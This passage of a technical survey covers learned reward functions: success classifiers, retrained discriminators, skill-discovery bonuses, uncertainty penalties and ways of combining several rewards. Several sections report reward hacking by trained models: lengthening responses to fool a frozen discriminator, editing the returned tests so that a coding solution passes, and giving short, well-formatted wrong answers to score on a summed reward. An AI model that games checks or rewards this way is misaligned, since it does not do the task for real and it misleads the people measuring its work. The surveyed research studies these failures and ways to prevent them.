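|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 25 |
| Cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Book | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 75 |

Training took between 90 minutes and four hours per task, and the user labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot passed through. That is little work for the improvement, but somebody has to be available while the robot trains, and what that person can see in the image limits how accurate the labels are.

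The zeros for the fixed classifier are weaker evidence of exploitation than they look. In a simulated version of the experiments, Singh and colleagues also trained policies on the correct reward, given only on success. On the door-opening task, both this reward and the fixed classifier failed in all but one run. So a policy can fail without exploiting an error, because it rarely encounters any reward. Retraining the classifier may help partly by making its scores rise gradually on the way to the goal. Singh and colleagues encouraged this by also training the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended to match.

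### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

Xu and Denil's remedy keeps the policy's states but not the claim that they are failures. The program treats them as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let w again be the share of successes in the mixture. The average loss from calling every unlabelled state a failure has two parts:

loss on unlabelled states = w × (loss on successes) + (1 − w) × (loss on failures)

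The user's examples let us estimate the loss from treating successes as failures. Subtracting w times that loss leaves the part that comes from real failures, even though nobody has identified any.

Suppose w is 0.3 and the classifier scores successes 0.9 and failures 0.2. The loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30 for a success labelled as a failure and −log 0.8 = 0.22 for a failure labelled as a failure. The average loss over the unlabelled states is 0.3 × 2.30 + 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.85. Subtracting 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.69 removes the penalty for giving the policy's successes a high score and leaves 0.16, the contribution of the failures.

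A flexible network can exploit this formula too, by memorising the user's examples. The subtracted term can then become so large that the estimated loss on failures is negative, which is impossible for a real loss. Xu and Denil therefore use a version from earlier work that sets a lower limit on the difference.

The method also requires the user's examples to look like the policy's successes, since otherwise the subtraction removes the wrong amount, and it requires the designer to supply w. By the same derivation as for an ordinary classifier, an ideal classifier trained with an assumed share w′ outputs the true probability of success multiplied by w′/w, capped at 1. If the designer assumes 40% and the policy succeeds 20% of the time, a state with a true probability of 0.4 scores 0.8. When the policy reaches 80%, the same assumption halves every score. The share changes throughout training,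 and it is the quantity that a success classifier is supposed to help measure. A rough guess may still be better than labelling every success a failure, as the ordinary method does. Xu and Denil report that their method outperformed adversarial imitation by a large margin on robot tasks with images.

The same idea applies to a reward model fitted to human ratings. A second classifier learns to recognise states that resemble the rated ones, using the rated states as positives and the policy's states as unlabelled examples. The reward is set to zero wherever this classifier's output is below 0.5. This removes the reward for moving to states where nobody has checked the model's ratings, but also for good behaviour that is new.

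### A frozen and a retrained discriminator compared

An origin discriminator is easier to retrain than a success classifier, because the program can label which behaviour came from the policy without human answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses this in an experiment on language models that isolates the effect of retraining.

The expert demonstrations are 4,000 responses that GPT-5.1 wrote for either adults or children. Each audience has its own discriminator, which receives eight numbers for each response instead of the text: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of several topics, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression that uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to compute D, the probability that a response is a demonstration. The policy is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct,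 a model with 3 billion parameters, and its reward is log D minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

The main comparison had two runs, both starting from a policy trained to reproduce the demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). One run used a discriminator that was fitted once and then frozen. The other refitted the discriminator during training, giving half the weight to the initial data and half to recent responses and matching demonstrations.

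The frozen discriminator had learned that demonstrations tend to be longer than the policy's responses. Its logit contained the terms 2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ² for adults and 3.75ℓ + 0.88ℓ² for children, where ℓ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) divided by 2,048. All the coefficients are positive, so the score keeps rising as the response grows. The policy's average response went from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Ignoring the terms that multiply length by other features, this growth multiplies the discriminator's odds that a response is a demonstration by about 11 for adults and 8 for children.

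With refitting, the average length stayed near 648 tokens. Once the policy's responses became longer than the demonstrations, length began to count against them.

Wiliński and colleagues measured quality by having another language model compare each response with one from the original model, on 400 new prompts per audience. Ties did not count. They repeated the comparison with length removed from the discriminator's input, and with policies that started directly from the original model.

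| Discriminator's input | Starting point | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | After fine-tuning | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| With length | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Without length | After fine-tuning | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |

The fine-tuned model won 79.0% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, so training on the frozen discriminator made it much worse, while training on the retrained one improved it. Without length as a feature, the frozen and retrained discriminators did about equally well, so almost all the benefit of retraining in this experiment came from closing one loophole. A designer who had noticed it could have closed it by deleting the feature. For the policies that started from the original model, deleting the feature raised the win rate more (from 67.0% to 83.2%) than retraining did (to 72.1%).

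However, retraining doesn't require anyone to know the loophole beforehand, an advantage these figures don't capture. A discriminator that reads raw text is harder to inspect than one with eight named inputs. The comparison covers only one model, and the error margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Even so, a difference of 28 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

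### AUC as an alarm

Wiliński and colleagues tracked the exploitation with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the discriminator scores a randomly chosen demonstration higher than a randomly chosen response from the policy, with ties counting half. If two demonstrations score 0.8 and 0.4 and two responses score 0.6 and 0.3, the demonstration scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect discriminator has an AUC of 1, and one that cannot distinguish demonstrations from responses has an AUC of 0.5.

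With retraining, the AUC on demonstrations held out from the discriminator's training was about 0.54. With the frozen discriminator it fell to 0.076, so the policy's response scored higher than the expert's in about 92% of pairs. A discriminator that is accurate for the current policy cannot have an AUC below 0.5. Its ideal score is p/(p + q), where p and q are the probabilities of the response under the expert and the policy. This score is higher for responses that the expert favors relative to the policy, so demonstrations score higher in at least half of pairs, counting ties as half. An AUC far below 0.5 shows that the discriminator is out of date and that reversing its scores would make it more accurate.

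The alarm requires no human labels, but it needs some tolerance, because an AUC slightly below 0.5 can simply mean that the policy avoids the expert's rarer habits. In the mug example, the first discriminator scored the handle 0.75 and the rim 0.25, and the expert used the handle in 90% of attempts. A policy trained on that frozen discriminator would learn to use only the handle, and the AUC would be 0.45 even though both grips work equally well. Wiliński and colleagues diagnosed exploitation from both the low AUC and the growing length.

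However, a high AUC does not guarantee a useful reward. Discriminators fitted to responses from a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, had an AUC of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. But when each discriminator was used to pick the best of 16 responses to the same prompt, the chosen response beat a random one in only 58.2% of comparisons (54.1% for adults, where the margin of error includes 50%). Separating the expert's responses from the model's is a different task from ranking the model's own responses, as Cui and colleagues found with their critic. The 16 responses were also very similar, so there was little to gain by choosing among them.

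*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* describes a similar failure with a discriminator that reads the full text. The researchers trained the student model on GPT-5's responses for one pass through the data, then trained the discriminator on the student's output for two passes and froze it. After about 300 training steps against this discriminator, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like GPT-5's. When the discriminator trained alongside the student, the researchers found no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

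This agrees with Wiliński and colleagues' result, and the agreement is more credible because the two discriminators are very different. But the researchers also guarded against this loophole themselves, by choosing which version of each student to evaluate based on its quality rating and whether its responses had an acceptable length. Retraining also depends on the discriminator's initial training. When the researchers skipped it, the student scored 49.0 on the main test instead of 50.8, slightly below the 49.2 from plain fine-tuning.

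### The reward becomes a moving target

A retrained discriminator learns to recognise the policy's current behaviour. Once the policy stops using a trick, it disappears from the negative examples, and nothing in the training data keeps the trick's score low, so the policy can return to it.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) report such cycles in *Escaping the Verifier*. Their method, RARO, trains one language model in two roles. As the policy, it answers questions after writing out its reasoning. As the critic, it is given the policy's answer and an expert's, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Without further measures, the policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic. Cai and colleagues therefore kept all past answers and drew half of the critic's training cases from them. With the stored answers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters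 solved 41.3% of a set of mathematical problems. Without them it solved 35.4%, slightly less than the 35.7% it solved after plain fine-tuning.

Allowing the critic to declare a tie addresses another weakness of retraining. As the policy approaches the expert, a critic that must choose between them does so nearly at random, and the policy's rewards become mostly noise. A tie gives both sides a fixed reward instead. Without this option, accuracy was 38.6%. Even with all these measures, when Cai and colleagues trained a model to write poems, both the rewards and the quality of the poems oscillated, although quality trended upward. Cai and colleagues leave open how much of the oscillation reflects the many ways of writing a good poem.

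*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, September 2026) uses the density ratio to explain why the reward changes during training. Like the logit of an ideal origin discriminator, the ideal reward is log(p/q), here up to a constant for each prompt, where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the distribution of the negatives. If all the negatives come from the current student, q changes after every update, and so does the reward. Ma and colleagues instead take half of the negatives from the current student and half from a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, which covers about the last 16 steps. The student still trains only on its own new responses.

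In one example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time. The current student does the reverse, and the pool contains both equally often. If the negatives come only from the current student, the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by log 16, or 2.77. If they come equally from the student and the pool, A makes up 35% of the negatives and the difference falls to 2.01. A still gets the higher reward, but the reward depends less on the current version of the student.

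The same formula also shows that old negatives can bias the reward. Suppose the student improves until it matches the teacher exactly, while the pool still contains equal numbers of A and B. The reward should now be the same for both answers. But A makes up 65% of the mixed negatives and B 35%, so A earns 0.77 more than B, and the reward pushes the student to give A more often than the teacher does. This error fades as newer responses replace the old ones, so keeping the pool small limits it. Ma and colleagues prove that old negatives make the reward more accurate if they reduce its random error by more than they add in bias of this kind, but the proof doesn't establish whether this condition holds in practice.

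Experiments suggest that keeping old negatives in the discriminator's training data often helps. They used two student models trained on GPT-5's responses, with the method from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* as the baseline and equal discriminator training for both methods. On a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer, old negatives raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and which of three language models judged the answers. The difference was positive on all four test sets for every student and judge, though these results share prompts and answers and so are not independent. In one training run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below 50% once with old negatives, compared with six times for the baseline. The gains are small, but keeping old negatives requires almost no extra resources.

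### Adding a check on correctness

Damani and colleagues multiply the discriminator's score by the result of a correctness check, and they tested this combination on a task where the check is flawed. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, write the solution in one file and return a second file with the tests unchanged. The check runs the returned tests, so the model can also pass by altering them. The discriminator sees both files and compares them with demonstrations from another model, which cheats in 10% of them.

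Reinforcement learning on the check alone led almost entirely to cheating. The cheating rate stayed above 96% even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, at every penalty strength Damani and colleagues tried. They suggest the penalty failed because it compares individual tokens, and a solution that cheats can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one. With the discriminator, the cheating rate was 1%, and the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

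Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues attribute the fall to the discriminator learning to recognise cheating as typical of the model once it was common. The density ratio supports this. If 10% of the demonstrations cheat and half of the policy's passing solutions do, an ideal discriminator scores cheating 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and honest solutions 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. Multiplying the two rewards then gives cheating a much lower reward, whereas adding them would still give it at least 1 for passing the altered tests.

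But the same formula predicts that some cheating should remain. Because 10% of the demonstrations contain cheating, a policy that cheated only 1% of the time would lead an ideal discriminator to score cheating 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91 and honest solutions 0.48. Perfect imitation would settle at 10%. The measured rate was lower than the formula predicts, presumably because the real discriminator didn't learn to reward such a small difference in frequency. Designers can't rely on that, and a retrained discriminator generally protects against cheating only as far as the demonstrations are free of it.

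The check in turn makes up for the discriminator's weakness. When trained on the discriminator's score alone, the model cheated little but hardly improved at the task. Each part of the reward blocks a shortcut that the other leaves open. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO, which uses no check, reached 57.5% on the mathematical problems, compared with 66.2% for training on a correct check.

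### Differences that retraining leaves in place

Retraining can teach the discriminator to detect only differences that are present in its input. Wiliński and colleagues' eight numbers do not measure whether a response is true, so a false statement that leaves the length, the topics and the two ratings unchanged doesn't lower the policy's reward, however often the program refits the discriminator. Retraining also doesn't help when the input contains the difference but the discriminator can't detect it, as with Christiano's copied pictures.

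Two of the eight numbers also come from a fixed language model, so a policy could learn to exploit its ratings. A discriminator offers some protection because it rewards resemblance to the demonstrations instead of the highest possible rating. If the policy's ratings rise far above those of the demonstrations, the discriminator can use the difference to identify the policy's outputs. When Wiliński and colleagues used the average of the two ratings directly as the reward, the fine-tuned model's win rate fell from 79.0% to 73.8%, while the retrained discriminator, whose input included the same ratings, raised it to 85.8%.

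Giving the discriminator more information creates other problems. Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories, and one version of the discriminator read the full text. It relied heavily on length even though it was retrained throughout. Retraining made the length of the stories swing up and down instead of drifting steadily. A discriminator that read only short summaries of plot, style and tone gave more stable training and better stories. Damani and colleagues write that engineering reduced the instability of their method but did not eliminate it.

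The policy also has to be able to remove the differences the discriminator finds. In Ma and colleagues' baseline run, the discriminator still told the teacher's responses from the student's with an average accuracy of 89%. Wiliński and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemma 3-4B. Without initial fine-tuning, the AUC stayed near 0.8 despite retraining, and the policy did no better than the original model. After fine-tuning, the retrained discriminator raised Gemma's win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%. Using the two ratings directly raised it to 75.9%, the reverse of the Qwen result.

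## Scores in states the classifier has not seen

Suppose a success classifier gives a camera image a score of 0.5. It may have trained on many similar images in which the edge of the shelf hid the book, and half of them were successes. Or it may have trained on nothing similar, and 0.5 is just what the network happens to output. More examples would leave the score at 0.5 in the first case, but a few could move it close to 0 or 1 in the second. Statisticians call uncertainty about the outcome itself aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of data epistemic.

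A classifier trained with cross-entropy outputs a single number that doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to mixed labels from uncertainty due to missing data, so a reward computed from that number treats the two alike. This matters because an exploring agent keeps entering states for which the classifier has no data.

### What exploring costs in skill discovery

With K equally likely skills, the usual skill reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's probability for the current skill, plus log K. This reward is close to log K in a familiar state that only one skill visits. In a new state, a discriminator with no information gives every skill a probability of 1/K, so the reward is 0. With 128 skills, the agent therefore receives about 4.85 (log 128) less reward for each step in a new state than for a step in a familiar state that only one skill visits.

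The new state might be ideal for the skill, since no other skill goes there, but the reward stays low until the discriminator has trained on that state. If the discriminator extrapolates badly and gives another skill a probability of 0.99, with the rest spread evenly, the reward is −4.6. Clipping negative rewards to zero prevents this, but a reward of zero is still 4.85 below the maximum.

Strouse, Baumli and colleagues call this problem pessimistic exploration in *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration* (2021). A low reward discourages the agent from visiting a state again, whatever the cause. If the reward is low because several skills end in that state, the policy does have to change, but if it is low because the discriminator lacks data, the agent only needs to visit the state again.

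Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, turn this into a proposition about an agent that also has a task. The agent maximises the task return plus β times the skill reward. The proposition says that if β is large enough, shifting the policy from a familiar state to an unseen one lowers this objective in the short term. It assumes that

- the discriminator trains on the current policy's behaviour and matches the actual frequencies with which the skills visit each state;
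- its output in an unseen state returns to the base rate, 1/K;
- the familiar state identifies the skill almost with certainty;
- the task reward is rare and arrives late, so it doesn't make up for the loss at once.

β need not be large in absolute terms. Suppose success gives a task reward of 1 and takes ten steps through new states. With K = 128 and γ = 0.99, the agent gives up skill rewards worth 46.4β on the way, and the success is worth 0.91. Ignoring what happens afterwards, the trip pays only if β is below about 0.02, even for an agent that is certain to succeed.

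The argument that Yang and colleagues call a proof rests on approximations, and the weakest seems to be that the discriminator's output returns to the base rate in states it has not seen. Neural networks extrapolate, so a discriminator that has learned that skill 7 goes east may be even more confident of skill 7 at a point further east than any it has trained on. In that case, the agent loses no reward by going there.

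The paper also considers a version of the reward in which a model predicts the state from the skill. The reward is highest for states that the model predicts well but the policy rarely visits. Because the model has trained only on visited states, these high-reward states tend to be slight variations on familiar ones, so this version doesn't encourage real exploration either.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to look for diversity only among successes. They sort the states in human demonstrations into three patterns, train a policy to imitate each pattern, and then improve it using only the task reward. In one task, the robot learned to fit a book into a caddy by turning it either clockwise or counterclockwise. They used the resulting behaviour to pretrain two larger robot-control models, which averaged 16.5% and 16.7% success on new tasks, compared with 13.5% and 9.4% when pretrained on data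 from ordinary reinforcement learning. But they didn't compare their method with skill-discovery methods, so the experiments don't show whether it improves on them. The remedy also requires demonstrations of success, which an agent exploring without a task does not have.

### A bonus for disagreement

Strouse and colleagues try to pay the agent back for the part of its loss that comes from missing data. They train N discriminators on the same data from different random starting points, compute the skill reward from their average prediction, and add a bonus they call DISDAIN:

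bonus = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, −Σ q log q, which is large when a prediction spreads its probability over many skills and zero when it is certain of one. Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. If both discriminators give each skill 0.5, the entropy of their average prediction and the average of their entropies are both 0.69, so the bonus is 0. If one discriminator gives the first skill 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average prediction is still 0.5 for each skill, and its entropy is still 0.69. Each discriminator is nearly certain, though, so its own entropy is 0.06 and the bonus is 0.64. The skill reward is 0 in both cases, so only the bonus distinguishes them.

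Strouse and colleagues derive the formula as the information that the true label would provide about the discriminator's parameters. The bonus lies between 0 and log N, and it shrinks as the discriminators train on a state and come to agree. In their four-room experiment N was 2, which limits the bonus to 0.69, but they multiplied it by 10. It could therefore reach 6.9, which is more than the 4.85 that an agent with 128 skills loses by stepping into an unknown state.

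Disagreement is only a proxy for a lack of data, though. If every discriminator outputs 1/K in a new state, they agree and the agent gets no bonus. The method works only if the discriminators extrapolate differently.

The agent in the four-room experiment received a reward only for the last state of each 20-step episode. Without the bonus, it learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With the bonus, it explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, and the best runs reached about 90 of the 103 possible. These results cover the best 10 of 20 runs for each method. The bonus also slowed learning and made the runs vary more. Training two discriminators without rewarding their disagreement helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from the bonus.

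A much simpler bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier episodes that ended in the same state, worked equally well. But it requires counting states, which is impractical with images, so Strouse and colleagues also tested DISDAIN on 57 Atari video games, with 64 skills and 40 discriminators. DISDAIN increased the number of skills on 52 games, and by more than five on 18 of them. Random network distillation, a standard novelty bonus that measures how badly one network predicts the output of a second, fixed network, helped on only 28 games, about as many as expected by chance. Strouse and colleagues suggest that such bonuses suit fixed task rewards better than a skill reward that changes throughout training.

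Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, object that one skill can use up the bonus for the others, because the bonus depends on the state and not on the skill. Once skill 7 has visited a new room often enough, the discriminators all assign the room to skill 7. Skill 12 then gets no bonus and a very low skill reward for going there, so it may stay stuck near the start even if there is plenty of unexplored space beyond the room.

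Their method picks a guide skill that ends near unexplored states and rewards poorly distinguished skills for imitating its actions. They compared it with Eysenbach and colleagues' method, which has no exploration bonus, and with DISDAIN. The figures are the percentage of the area that the learned skills reached, averaged over ten runs. In the ant mazes, the agent controls a simulated four-legged robot.

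| Environment | No bonus | Disagreement bonus | Guide skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty maze | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Y maze | 69.8 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| W maze | 71.5 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
| S maze | 52.8 | 61.3 | 88.5 |
| Bottleneck maze | 52.4 | 61.7 | 86.3 |
| Ant, empty maze | 72.7 | 70.1 | 98.9 |
| Ant, U maze | 46.8 | 45.8 | 68.3 |
| Ant, Π maze | 22.5 | 22.9 | 39.0 |

The disagreement bonus helped in the simple mazes with walls but not with the ant. This fits the objection of Kim and colleagues, although total coverage can't show whether the bonus failed because other skills had used it up. In the empty maze, the agent reached every part without any bonus, so the exploration penalty can't be universal. Presumably the discriminator extrapolated well from coordinates in open space, whereas walls force an agent to pass through places where the skills look alike.

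*COLLIE* (2026) still describes a lack of exploration as a weakness of the mutual-information reward and lists several later remedies. One replaces mutual information with a measure that also depends on how far apart the skills' states are.

### Success classifiers that score every visited state zero

A success classifier trained with the policy's own states labelled as failures has a similar problem. In the simplest case, the classifier has a separate parameter for each state, so training on one state doesn't affect another. If the policy has visited a state N times and the state occurs G times among the user's examples of success, maximum likelihood (equivalently, minimising cross-entropy) gives it a score of G/(N + G). If the state isn't among the examples, its score drops to 0 after one visit and is still 0 after 1,000.

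A neural network can do much the same by drawing a sharp boundary anywhere between the visited states and the examples of success. All visited states then score close to 0, even those near the goal, so the reward doesn't favour one over another. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a maze where the agent starts at the top left and the goal is at the bottom right. Stopping the classifier's training early and penalising large weights made the scores smoother, but the scores no longer identified the goal accurately and could lead the agent to the wrong place.

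They propose a different way to compute the score, conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML). To score a state, the program does the following:

1. It adds the state to the training data with the label "success", trains the classifier fully, and records the probability p₁ that the classifier gives to success in this state.
2. It goes back to the original data, adds the state with the label "failure", trains again, and records the probability p₀ that the classifier gives to failure.
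3. The score is p₁/(p₁ + p₀).

If the data contain nothing similar to the state, the classifier can fit either label easily, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the score is close to 0.5. If the data contain many similar failures, one added success hardly changes the classifier, so p₁ is small and the score is low.

With a separate parameter for each state, the score of a state visited N times without success follows directly. Adding one success makes it one success in N + 1 cases, so p₁ = 1/(N + 1). Adding one failure leaves only failures, so p₀ = 1. The score is

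(1/(N + 1)) / (1/(N + 1) + 1) = 1/(N + 2)

A state scores 0.5 before the first visit, 0.33 after one visit, 0.1 after eight and 0.01 after 98. If the state also occurs G times among the examples of success, the same calculation gives (G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

Without any successes, the score therefore acts as an exploration bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. With a neural network, the score also guides the agent towards success, because states that resemble the examples of success are easier to label as successes. When Li, Gupta and colleagues trained a robot arm to lift a ball to a point high above a table, the score rose towards that point even at heights the ball had never reached.

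CNML still combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number. A state that the policy has never visited scores 0.5. A true success state that occurs 100 times among the user's examples and 100 times among the policy's states scores 101/202, also 0.5. An agent that has learned the task can therefore get as much reward for first visiting an unknown state as for succeeding. In this simple case the extra reward is brief, because the unknown state's score drops to 0.33 after that visit.

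### MURAL's cost and results

Training a classifier twice for every score is slow. Li, Gupta and colleagues measured 15 to 21 seconds per state, and estimated that a round of training with 1,000 new samples would take four to six hours. Their method, MURAL, uses meta-learning, which here means training the network's starting parameters so that a single small update gives nearly the same result as full retraining. This reduces the time to about 0.009 seconds per state, compared with 0.0004 for an ordinary classifier. A round takes 39 to 74 seconds with MURAL and 20 to 48 with an ordinary classifier, so MURAL at most about doubles the total training time.

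The tests of MURAL covered seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robotic hand moving an object. Each task came with 150 examples of success, and each method was run five times. MURAL generally learned faster than VICE, which uses an ordinary classifier, and than VICE with a separate novelty bonus. In one comparison, VICE got stuck at a position horizontally close to the goal. MURAL avoided this without searching everywhere, visiting only about 70% of the possible states.

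Two further tests separate the effect of the exploration bonus from that of guidance toward the goal. When Li, Gupta and colleagues left the examples of success out of the CNML calculation and added its result to an ordinary classifier's score, the agent did poorly. When they divided a maze into 256 cells and scrambled the coordinates, so that similar coordinates no longer meant nearby places, MURAL still solved it in most runs but was less effective than in the original maze. Both parts seem to contribute. However, the classifier's input in all these tasks was positions and joint angles. It has yet to be tested whether a single update approximates CNML equally well with camera images, where similarity is a weaker guide to distance from the goal.

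### Optimism or caution

A bonus for uncertainty helps the agent explore, but it also rewards the agent for going where the score is least reliable. Suppose five success classifiers give a real success an average score of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and an unfamiliar failure an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the reward is the average plus twice the standard deviation, the success gets 0.94 and the failure 1.10. Subtracting twice the standard deviation instead gives the success 0.86 and the failure −0.10.

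The bonus does little lasting harm if someone labels the failure and the classifiers train on it. Their scores then fall, their disagreement disappears, and the agent has wasted only a few attempts. If the classifiers are frozen, the failure keeps earning 1.10 and the reward does not steer the policy away from it. In skill discovery, the program itself draws the skill label, so every visit to a new state produces a correctly labelled example without human labelling. Optimism is therefore much safer there than with a fixed success classifier.

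Some recent methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) keep collecting people's choices between responses during training, which lets them be optimistic and favour responses whose reward is uncertain. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes a method that, in each round, compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, refits the reward model to all the data so far, and adds a bonus for uncertainty before updating the policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) steers the model towards uncertain responses without calculating the uncertainty explicitly, because earlier methods that did so needed too much computation for large language models.

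When the reward model is fixed, researchers more often turn the bonus into a penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does so with almost the same signal as random network distillation. A small network learns to predict the features that a frozen network computes from familiar responses. Its error tends to be large on unfamiliar responses, and the method lowers each response's reward according to this error when picking the best of several. The paper's experiments found less reward exploitation, but its proof that caution helps covers only a simplified linear case. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features lie far from those of the fine-tuned model's usual responses, relative to how much those features normally vary.

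Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both attitudes from one formula. If r is the uncertain reward of a response, the policy should receive

±β log E[exp(±r/β)]

where β is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The plus signs give an optimistic reward and the minus signs a cautious one. Suppose a response is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability and β is 0.5. Its average reward is 0.5, its optimistic reward is 0.72 and its cautious reward is 0.28. A response that is certainly worth 0.4 therefore loses to it on average but wins under caution. As β grows, both versions approach the average, and as it shrinks, the cautious one approaches the worst case, which corresponds to taking the minimum over an ensemble.

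None of these corrections detects errors in the labels. If every labeller overlooks the gripper holding the book against the shelf, all five classifiers agree on a score close to 1 for that state, so neither a bonus nor a penalty has any effect.

A third option is to train the policy to vary its answers when the reward is uncertain. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses several possible reward functions. The policy produces a set of answers to each question, and the objective takes the highest score in the set under each reward function and averages these scores. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and one accepts only answer A while the other accepts only answer B. With two answers per question, a policy that always gives A scores 0.5, while one that chooses randomly between A and B scores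 0.75. If the first reward function instead has a probability of 0.8, the best policy gives A 80% of the time.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on math problems. Eight judges graded its answers, and six, three or only one of them had the correct answer, depending on the experiment. Their method coped better with the unreliable judges than ordinary training on the average grade. It also did better than two cautious rewards, the minimum grade and the average minus the standard deviation.

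But the experiment puts cautious scoring rules at an unusual disadvantage. Judges with different answers can never all approve the same response, so the minimum is always zero. The average minus the standard deviation is negative for any response that some but fewer than half of the judges approve. With three correct judges out of eight, the right answer gets 0.375 − 0.484 = −0.11, less than the 0 for an answer that no judge accepts. The result of GX-Chen and colleagues therefore supports hedging among conflicting judges more than it counts against caution with classifiers that agree on familiar cases and differ on new ones.

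## Taking the minimum over several scores

Many tasks have more than one criterion. A robot that shelves a book should put it in its place, let go of it and leave the other books standing, and a designer can train a separate classifier for each requirement. If the scores at one moment are D₁ to Dₙ, the designer can use the lowest as the reward for that moment:

r = min(D₁, …, Dₙ)

Taking the minimum is attractive because a high score on one criterion cannot make up for a failure on another. The table compares three behaviours under a sum, a product and a minimum.

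| Scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.081 | 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.405 | 0.5 |

Under the sum, a robot that probably knocks over the other books (first row) gets more reward than one that does moderately well on everything (second row). The product and the minimum reverse that order. The third row has a lower minimum than the second but a higher product, because high scores can still partly make up for a low one in a product.

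### How agents exploit a sum

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematical problems and gave equal weight to the accuracy, format and length of its answers. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers, which score 0 for accuracy but 1 each for format and length, or 2 of the possible 3 points. Its average accuracy on three test sets fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after.

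None of the three components was faulty. Yuan and colleagues blame adding them together, because the sum doesn't show where the points come from and rewards whatever is easiest to improve. Once most answers in a group are wrong, the model also has few correct ones to learn from. Training on the sum doesn't always fail, since a weaker model trained on the same sum improved from 8.5% to 15.9%.

A minimum would give (0, 1, 1) a reward of 0, but it would give the same reward to a correct answer in the wrong format. With three yes-or-no scores, a sum can take four values and a minimum only two. Yuan and colleagues keep the sum but change its weights during training, giving more weight to components that are low on average, unstable or no longer improving. This raised the first model's accuracy to 60.7%. Their experiments show that a fixed sum can fail, but they don't test a minimum.

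Choosing better fixed weights can be unreliable. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried this with language models that write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. For a Llama model, every attempt to emphasise one aspect of quality worsened every aspect, including the emphasised one. A Qwen model was easier to steer, but extra weight on pragmatic quality raised it by only 0.023 and lowered syntactic quality by 0.079.

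Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in an agent that answers questions by searching a text collection. The reward was a score for correctness plus a score for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive, repeated and malformed searches. At step 1,000 the reward was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% since step 500. The size of that fall is uncertain because two later evaluations of Verma's best agent differ by almost 8 percentage points.

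Verma's remedy is a gate. If F is the correctness score, between 0 and 1, and B is the sum of the other components, the reward becomes

F + F · σ(F) · B

where σ is the sigmoid. The factor in front of B is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a correct answer, so good searching earns nothing unless the answer is at least partly right. Wasteful searching also costs nothing when the answer is wrong, because the gate blocks the penalties too. Unlike a minimum, the gate treats one criterion as a condition for the rest, and a correct answer with poor searching still gets most of its reward. In Verma's runs, an agent without the gate survived but performed worse.

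### Requiring the criteria to hold together

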